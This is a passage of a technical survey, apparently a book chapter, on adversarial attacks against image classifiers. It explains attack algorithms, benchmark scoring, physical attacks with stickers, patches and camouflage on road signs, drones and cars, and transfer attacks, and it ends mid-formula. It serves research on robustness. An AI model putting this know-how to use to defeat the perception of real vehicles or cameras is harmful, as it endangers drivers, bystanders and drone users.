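The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), introduced by Papernot and colleagues, tries to change few pixel values but doesn't limit how much each one changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) summarizes how it selects them. For each pair of pixel values, JSMA computes how much increasing both would change the target class's logit (α) and the sum of all the other logits (β). Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ.

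A pair with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6, so the attack chooses it over a pair with α = 5 and β = −1, which scores 5. The attack sets the chosen pair of pixel values to an extreme of the pixel range, recomputes the gradients and picks another pair. It stops when the model predicts the target class or when it has changed too many values.

JSMA's rule treats all logits other than the target's alike. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises that of a very unlikely class by 15, JSMA may reject it, even though that class would still not win. The search also takes a lot of computation. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 colour values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that comparing all pairs takes about 2³⁶ operations per step, or nearly 70 billion. They therefore counted JSMA as failing on ImageNet.

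### Carlini–Wagner: paying for distance

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and tested its parts separately. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x + \delta)$$

where f is a loss that is positive until the model gives the target class t. Suppose an image is 2 units from the boundary and f falls steadily from 2 to 0 on the way there. For a perturbation of length d, the attack minimises d² + c(2 − d) up to the boundary, which gives d = c/2. With c = 1 it stops at 0.5 and fails, and with c = 4 it just arrives.

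A much larger c also succeeds, but on a curved network the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, and the distance has almost no influence on them. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In the main comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps for each, up to 200,000 steps per image.

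They tested seven versions of f on MNIST. The version they adopted uses logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, this loss always succeeded, and its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 3.47 for a randomly chosen target. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with a larger average norm of 4.35. Three losses based directly on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of attempts.

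With probabilities, no single c suits the whole path. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost steadily, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. If the target trails by 14 logits in a two-class model, its probability is about one in a million and the slope is about as small, whereas at the boundary the slope is 0.25. A value of c large enough to move the image at the start is therefore far too large near the boundary.

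The confidence parameter, κ, sets how far the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit before f stops falling. A tie is enough when κ = 0, while κ = 5 requires a lead of 5, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as its nearest rival. Raising κ makes the perturbation larger but more likely to fool other models.

The attack keeps pixels in range without clipping by writing each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w. It then rounds the pixels to whole levels on the 0–255 scale. Rounding can undo a perturbation this small. If it does, a search adjusts one pixel at a time until the attack works again.

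Other norms need different methods. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so penalising it shrinks the change to one pixel while the next largest grows, and the optimisation can alternate between the two indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% after each success. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack, fix the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and run the attack again on the rest. This attack starts with every pixel free to change and gradually removes pixels from that set, unlike JSMA, which starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

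The improvement was large under ℓ2 and ℓ0. In the ℓ2 comparison below, Carlini–Wagner tried many target classes and kept the easiest, which takes far more computation than a single DeepFool run.

| Average perturbation (0–1 scale) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while JSMA changed 45 when it used probabilities and 56 when it used logits. Under ℓ∞, BIM's perturbations were nearly as small as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and BIM ran about ten times faster. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations were smaller, averaging 0.0078 against 0.0092 for Carlini–Wagner.

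### DDN and FMN: adjusting the size during the run

Rerunning an attack for every value of c wastes computation, so PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) updates the penalty weight and the perturbation in the same run. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and FMN (fast minimum-norm) use a radius instead of a penalty weight. The radius works like PGD's budget but changes after every step.

FMN first estimates the distance to the boundary from the loss and its gradient, much as DeepFool does, and uses that as its radius. It then takes a normalised gradient step and projects the result back within the radius. The radius shrinks if the image now fools the model and grows otherwise. With a 10% adjustment, a success at radius 1 reduces it to 0.9, and a failure at 0.9 raises it to 0.99. The adjustments get smaller during the run, so the radius settles near the distance to the boundary. FMN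 keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has found.

DDN follows the same idea under ℓ2, but after each step it rescales the perturbation to exactly the current radius. The gradient controls only the direction, and past successes and failures control the size. Both attacks spend much of the run close to the boundary, so they can move along it to a point nearer the original image, which DeepFool can't do.

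### σ-zero: making a count differentiable

The ℓ0 norm gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Reducing one pixel's change from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves the count the same, and the count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as zero. The attack adds the sum of these values to the logit difference and takes normalised gradient steps to lower both. The approximation alone would leave many tiny changes, so after each step σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the attack is succeeding, which undoes more of the changes, and lowers it when the attack fails.

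### Auto-PGD: halving the step

PGD's fixed steps can keep overshooting a nearby peak in the loss. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points in the run. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found hasn't improved since that check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

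In the earlier example, with a peak 0.1 away and steps of 0.25, at most about half of the steps raise the loss, so the rule halves the step to 0.125. A step of that size from the same start lands within 0.025 of the peak, and later halvings can bring it closer. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into each new step. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

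### How AttackBench scores an attack

Papers introducing a new attack usually give evidence that it beats older ones, but the models, software and amounts of computation vary from paper to paper. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, counting an implementation separately for each norm. It used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and left some of the weaker implementations out of the ImageNet tests. Each attack could use up to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

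The comparison between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks used a search for the smallest budget at which each fixed-budget attack worked. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found a budget that fails and one that works, it narrows the gap between them. The 2,000 passes are split across ten such trials.

The optimality score compares each attack with the best result from all of them combined. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack found for them have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. As ε grows from 0 to 4, robust accuracy falls from 100% to zero, and the area under that curve is 2.5. An attack that needs 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 6 leaves an area of 2.75 over the same range. One that never succeeds leaves an area of 4. The score is the share of the possible reduction that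 the attack achieved:

$$\frac{4 - 2.75}{4 - 2.5} \approx 0.83$$

Cinà and colleagues average this over the models and report it as a percentage, which is different from the success rate. For example, FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, although it fooled the models on 97.6% of images at some perturbation budget.

The hardest image strongly affects the score. If the fourth image in the example had needed a perturbation of 40, and the tested attack had missed it, the score would have been 99%, even though the attack did no better on the other three. So a difference of one point can mean different things on different models. Nor does a score of 98% or 99% show that an attack is within 1% or 2% of the smallest perturbation for a typical image.

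### Which attacks came first

| Norm | Highest score on CIFAR-10 | Highest score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9 | DDN, ahead of targeted Auto-PGD at 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 |

Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, BIM scored 94.6 with the budget search, three points below the highest score, so most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking many steps, and better step rules add much less. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, PDPGD scored 97.3 and took about a third as long as Auto-PGD, so a tester with limited time could reasonably prefer it.

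The averages hide large differences between models. DeepFool averaged 40.6 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, but it scored 67.2 on the undefended model and only 0.9 on one whose defence masks gradients. Masking makes gradients a poor guide to adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. On that model, DDN scored 83.2 and one version of Auto-PGD scored 95.8. DDN came first on only two of the five CIFAR-10 models but did at least fairly well on all of them.

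Carlini–Wagner isn't among the top five attacks under any norm. Its best ℓ2 implementation averaged about 82 on CIFAR-10. The limit of 2,000 passes puts it at a large disadvantage, since it normally runs thousands of steps for each value of c. The ranking shows that newer attacks use limited computation better, but it doesn't establish that Carlini–Wagner finds larger perturbations without that limit.

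Every score is relative to the attacks tested, because nobody knows the true smallest perturbations for networks of this size. The ℓ0 test had only six implementations, and σ-zero's own results largely set the standard it was judged against, so its near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the benchmark's authors also created leading attacks. Cinà is the first author of σ-zero, Rony of DDN and Pintor of FMN. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the rankings.

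### Why the same attack scores differently

Auto-PGD under ℓ1 scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 with its original code but about 26 with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to the number of random starts, which was five in the library and one in the original. Restarts made PGD stronger in tests without a shared limit, but here they used up the limit at the larger budgets, so the search ended before it reached the smaller ones.

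Restarts may not explain the whole drop. The library's version also did worse under ℓ∞, but the drop was only from 97.5 to 77.5. The 90.9 came from a variant of Auto-PGD whose steps and projection were designed for ℓ1, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9 and 97.0. The original used cross-entropy by default, and AdvLib used the logit-difference ratio. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, name restarts and the choice of loss as frequent causes of such gaps. But neither paper reports a test that changes only the loss, and the same two versions scored within about two points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. The loss may well matter on ImageNet, but other differences in the code could also have contributed to the gap of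 almost 60 points.

Some differences come from how a library handles several images at once. In the main tests, the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. When it received one image at a time, it scored about 98.5 under ℓ∞, level with the best. Some versions of Carlini–Wagner use two backward passes per step where one would do, so they can run about a third fewer steps within the same limit on total passes. Many implementations also return the last image they produced, even if an earlier one was better. AttackBench recorded the best image from each run, so anyone who uses the same code directly may get worse results than its score suggests.

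### What the leaders have in common

Nearly all the high-scoring attacks normalise the gradient or use only its signs, so a small gradient doesn't produce a tiny step. The attacks ranked first also shorten their steps during the run. Few of the high-scoring attacks use momentum or Adam, the optimiser in Carlini–Wagner. Cinà and colleagues compared complete attacks and didn't measure the effect of removing each ingredient separately. BIM scores highly with fixed steps, which suggests that shortening the steps helps less than normalising the gradient, at least under ℓ∞.

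In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested combinations of seven minimum-norm attacks. They used 17 defended models to decide how to divide up to 12,000 passes per image among the attacks. At each stage, their method chose the attack that improved the combined result most per extra pass. One of the seven was a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius during the run, as FMN does.

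Under ℓ0, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 passes. The new Auto-PGD received 9,000 under ℓ1 and 7,500 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, about three-quarters went to two attacks that, like PDPGD, adjust a penalty weight as they run. DDN received none, although it had led AttackBench's ℓ2 rankings. The method can leave out a strong attack that finds nearly the same perturbations as those already selected, so DDN's absence doesn't show that it is weak. The Auto-PGD passes were split between cross-entropy and the logit-difference ratio under all three norms, which suggests that each loss finds some small perturbations that the other misses.

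## Do the changes survive printing, photographing and other handling?

The attacks described so far all change an image file that goes straight to the classifier. When the classifier gets its images from a camera, an attacker controls only the scene in front of the camera. Printing shifts colours, lenses blur fine detail, and software crops and resizes the photo before classifying it. These changes could easily erase a perturbation of a few levels out of 255.

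### From printer to phone

Kurakin and colleagues tested this in 2016 on Inception v3. They printed clean images and their adversarial versions on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. They then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software find the images in the photo, correct the perspective and crop each image to its original square shape. They discarded any photo in which the software missed a corner, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images.

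The experiments used two sets of 102 images for each attack and budget. One set was random. The other, the prefiltered set, contained only images that the model classified correctly when clean and got wrong after the attack, with at least 80% confidence and with the correct class outside its top five. The prefiltered set imitates an attacker who can choose which picture to alter and tests the altered file before printing it.

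Their measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after some transformation T, such as printing and photographing. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the model assigns image X to class y, and 0 otherwise. For clean images Xₖ with correct classes yₖ and adversarial versions X′ₖ, the rate is

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(X'_k, y_k)\big)\,C(T(X'_k), y_k)}{\sum_k C(X_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(X'_k, y_k)\big)}$$

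Suppose the model labels eight of ten clean images correctly, and the attack fools it on five of those eight. Only those five count toward the destruction rate. If the model labels two of the five altered images correctly after they are photographed, the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The table gives the results for a budget of ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Accuracy on files, random set | Accuracy on photos, random set | Destruction rate, random set | Destruction rate, prefiltered set |
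|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on files and the weakest on photos, while FGSM was almost as effective on photos as on files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Perturbations with smaller budgets survived less often. At ε = 2, the destruction rates on random images were 61.1% for FGSM, 71.7% for BIM and 82.1% for the least-likely-class method.

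Photographing also caused errors on clean images, so some of the adversarial images that appeared to survive it were misclassified because of the photographing, not the attack. In the prefiltered test of the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, the model misclassified 6.9% of the adversarial photos and 7.8% of the clean ones, so there was no sign that the attack still had any effect. For FGSM at ε = 16, it misclassified 94.9% of the adversarial photos and 18.2% of the clean ones, so most of the errors on adversarial photos clearly came from the perturbation.

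### Why confident successes fared worse

Prefiltering should help the attacker by lowering the destruction rate. It did so for FGSM at all four budgets, but it raised the rate for both iterative methods at all four. Each rate comes from at most 102 images, and some of the random-set rates come from only about 50, but eight increases out of eight are unlikely to be chance. The destruction rate already excludes attacks that failed before the image was printed, so the prefiltered and random sets differ mainly in how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

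Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", in which the effect of one pixel's change depends on the exact values of others. The earlier two-input loss, x₁ + x₂(0.3 − x₁), shows how this could happen. The iterative attack ended at (1, −1) with a loss of 1.7, but lowering x₂ raises the loss only while x₁ is above 0.3. If a camera brought x₁ back to 0.2 and left x₂ at −1, the loss would be 0.1, less than if the attack had never changed x₂. FGSM computes all its changes from a single gradient, so it can't tune them to one another. The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because Kurakin and colleagues ran no experiment that separated co-adaptation from other differences between the attacks.

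They did test simpler transformations one at a time, on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial image. This fits the idea that the adversarial changes are fragile because they depend on fine detail. Brightening a picture keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels, but blurring averages the pixels together, so a change of +8 beside one of −8 cancels out.

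### The objection from a moving camera

Photographing a printed image with a phone held straight above it is an easy test for a perturbation to pass. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a car sees a road sign from many distances and angles, and that a perturbation computed for one view would fail in most of the others. A car that classified most frames correctly would usually still respond correctly to the sign.

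The researchers photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the photos, and attacked them with FGSM, BIM and L-BFGS. The target was YOLO, an object detector, which must locate objects in a scene as well as label them. They deliberately gave FGSM a very large budget, allowing it to change each pixel value by up to 51 on the 0–255 scale. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

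| Attack on the detector | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| BIM | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |

At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered printed signs and 29% of those altered with BIM. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the perturbation made little difference. But YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the result is a poor test of whether it would resist an attack on a sign it usually detects.

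Greater distance did not always weaken the attack. When Lu and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on a separate traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. These perturbations were coarser, which probably made them easier to pick up from farther away. A perturbation may therefore have a distance at which it works best. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build one that works at most distances and angles. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

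### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, took the obvious next step and put the changing views into the attack itself. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one altered image x′ that works on average over a chosen range of transformations T:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

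Here t is one random transformation, such as a rotation with some added noise, and 𝔼 is the average over all of them. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the transformation. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the difference d between the altered and original images after both are transformed. Athalye and colleagues measured d as ℓ2 distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.

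The attack estimates its gradient by sampling, because it can't compute the average over infinitely many rotations and lighting conditions. At each step it draws a fresh batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and averages the results. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the objective at a rate of 3 when the camera faces the image, but lowers it at a rate of 2 in each of two tilted views. The average is (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so the attack darkens the pixel, although an attack on the straight view alone would brighten it. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that help in only one view, leaving those that help in most views to build up over many steps.

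The same method works on solid objects if the attacker alters the object's surface pattern, or texture, and treats rendering as the transformation. For a fixed pose and lighting, a simple renderer makes each pixel of the picture a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore Mx + b, where x is the texture, and this is easy to differentiate. Each new pose needs a new M and b, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 renderings at each step but replaced as few as eight of them between steps.

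They tested the method on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes.

| Test | Classified as the target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered photographs, simulated transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 altered 3D textures, simulated poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photos | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photos | 59% | 10% |

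The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it classified the altered turtle as something other than a rifle, the most common label was "revolver".

Perturbations had to be larger to survive more conditions. Those of the 3D textures were on average about a hundred times as large as those of the photographs, by Athalye and colleagues' per-pixel colour measure. Some ranges of transformations are too wide for any perturbation to survive, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value. The method is also not guaranteed to work under conditions the attacker did not sample. A crude model of cameras, lighting and printing errors was good enough here, even though the 3D printer reproduced colours badly.

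The turtle is better evidence against Lu and colleagues' objection about angles than against their objection about distance. It was photographed from all sides, but when Athalye and colleagues computed its texture, the simulated camera's farthest distance was at most 20% greater than its closest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. Two printed objects are also a small sample, and the attack succeeded quite a bit less often on the baseball.

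### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, covered a much wider range of distances. Like EOT, their method averages the loss over many views, but it includes real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects. A mask confines the perturbation to the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the background. A penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce.

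"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" uses visible changes because a camera may fail to register very faint ones. The researchers tried to keep the changes inconspicuous, and shaped some of them like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. They tested altered stop signs on two classifiers they had built, one for 17 common American signs and the other for German signs with the American stop sign added. The stationary tests used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. For the drive-by tests, they filmed with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet from the sign, and classified every tenth frame. The attack counted as successful only if the classifier classified the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

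| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Fainter changes were less reliable. When Eykholt and colleagues altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign and penalised the size of the perturbation more heavily, the success rate was 73.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the sign was different, but the lower rate is consistent with the EOT results.

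These results resolve the objection about distance for classifiers, but they relied heavily on Eykholt and colleagues cropping every image by hand to position the sign as the perturbation required. When they cropped more randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers' targeted success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Most of the remaining images were still misclassified, for overall error rates of 90% and 100%, respectively.

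Lu and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that a car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and they reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Two months later, the same group largely answered its own objection. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described a construction that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, and also worked with physical objects, but it needed perturbations large enough for anyone to see.

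### Adversarial patches

If the change will be visible anyway, the attacker may not need to alter an existing object. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a printed sticker that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene to make a classifier report a chosen class. The sticker covers only part of the picture, but its pixels can take any value.

They computed it with a variant of EOT that also averages over pictures. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the picture x with patch p pasted in at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The patch is the solution of

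$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

Because the pictures x vary from step to step, the patch can't depend on any particular background. The attacker can compute it once, without knowing what will be in the scene, and anyone can print a copy.

In the best-known demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits how classifiers learn. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective.

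The patch has to be far larger than a perturbation computed for one known image because it must work in any scene and at any position. A version disguised with a tie-dye pattern kept much of its effectiveness. The printed patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app whose model was not used to compute it, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Brown and colleagues argued that attackers may not care about being noticed, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and anyone who saw the patch might mistake it for art. They concluded that defending only against small perturbations is not enough.

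*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put the pattern on the camera, as a sticker of dots, instead of on the objects in view. The dots alter the image, but people looking through the camera hardly notice them. An attacker needs physical access to the camera to attach the sticker.

### Tests on deployed systems

Nearly all of these experiments used models that the researchers had built or downloaded. In a commercial product, the model runs alongside other software, and the maker rarely publishes its weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers had no access to the model, but their altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

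Physical attacks were less successful in a later, larger set of tests. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks from academic papers worked reliably on certain systems but did not generalise to the others. A high success rate on an academic model is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a commercial car.

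One likely reason is what the researchers call spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory for some distance, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed in every frame. If the attack works in 90% of frames and the camera takes 20 frames on the approach, the sign stays hidden throughout only about 12% of the time, assuming that the frames are independent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would be higher. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because a single error may be enough. With a 10% chance per frame, the car would detect the false sign in at least one of the 20 frames about 88% of the time, under the same assumption. The researchers rescored older attacks with measures that account for this memory, since a plain average over frames doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

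A full driving system has more layers that can absorb errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. But it also cites a case in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

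Drones that follow a person have proved easier to fool than the cars. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed an adversarial pattern on an umbrella, which drew tracking drones dangerously close to the person holding it. It succeeded every time against a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew. It also affected all three commercial drones they tested, from DJI and HoverAir, and some of these demonstrations ended with the drone captured or crashed. These drones keep their distance by holding the box that the tracker draws around the person at a constant size. The pattern shrinks that box, as if the person were moving away, so the drone flies closer to compensate. The drone's movement helps the attacker, because each error brings it closer and the next frame starts from there.

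Attacks developed in simulation also still work less well in the real world. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) computed a camouflage pattern for vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA, then applied it to a 1:18 scale model car rather than a full-size one and photographed the car from various distances and angles and in various conditions. The pattern fooled three groups of vision models in 66%, 73% and 71% of cases, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the real ones, the same weakness that Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged in EOT.

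TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a test in August 2026 in which Bill Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read licence plates. The pattern is meant to stop the software from flagging the car as a vehicle, although the car still appears in the footage. Swearingen said, "We proved it was effective," but he was judging his own pattern after a first public test, and a drive past one camera can't show how often it works. The test also provides little evidence about gradient-based attacks, because Swearingen's patterns came from reinforcement learning, in which a model proposed patterns, tried them on detection software and adjusted them according to the results, over about 31 million tests.

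## When does an attack computed on one model fool another?

A black-box attacker can use the gradients of one model, the surrogate, to compute adversarial examples against another, the victim. An adversarial example transfers if it fools the victim too. The attacker doesn't need to send the victim any test images beforehand, so the victim's owner has no unusual traffic to notice.

How often an attack transfers to another model depends heavily on the attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. They computed most of the attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255 on the 0–1 scale, and untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the resulting images on ResNet-50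 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another) and five defended models.

BIM fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate model used to compute the attacks, on 99.6% of the images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. But FGSM transferred better to the victim, an older convolutional network called VGG-16, fooling it on 54.6% of the images, compared with 36.5% for BIM.

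### How an attack overfits its surrogate

The usual explanation comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which compares making an adversarial example to training a model. A model that fits its training images too closely does badly on new ones, and an iterative attack can similarly fit an image too closely to one network. Two networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each has its own irregularities. BIM climbs to a nearby peak in the surrogate's loss, which the victim's loss may not have. FGSM takes one coarse step, so it can't follow these irregularities.

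Dong and colleagues used BIM to compute attacks on Inception v3, then tested them on three other networks. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, the success rate on those networks gradually fell.

The step size may also help explain why BIM transfers worse than FGSM. Ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly 16/255, so any colour value that reverses direction along the way ends up short of the limit. FGSM moves nearly every value the full distance, and larger perturbations generally transfer better. But when Dong and colleagues computed the attacks on three networks together and tested them on a fourth, BIM did better than FGSM whichever network they held out, with success rates of 72.1% and 45.7% in one case. The budget and step size hadn't changed, so overfitting to a single surrogate was probably the larger problem.

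### Momentum and look-ahead

Dong and colleagues' remedy was momentum, which Auto-PGD later used too. Their attack, MI-FGSM, repeats

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total the attack keeps at each step. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far.

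Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient, in millionths, is 3 at the first step and −1 at each of the next two. BIM raises the pixel once and lowers it twice. With μ = 1 the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so MI-FGSM raises it all three times. MI-FGSM can therefore keep moving a pixel in the direction of a large gradient despite a few small gradients of the opposite sign, which may reflect only the surrogate's irregularities. Dong and colleagues confirmed that MI-FGSM's successive updates pointed in more similar directions than BIM's. They also acknowledged that steadier updates make the perturbation larger in the ℓ2 norm, which may itself help the attack transfer.

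Images computed with Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time for FGSM, 22.8% for BIM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues used only photographs that all seven of their models classified correctly, so none of these errors existed before the attack. They tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked around 1.

NI-FGSM adds a look-ahead, which it borrows from an optimisation method known as Nesterov's accelerated gradient. Momentum will carry the image some distance whatever the next gradient is, so the attack computes that gradient at the point

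$$x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t$$

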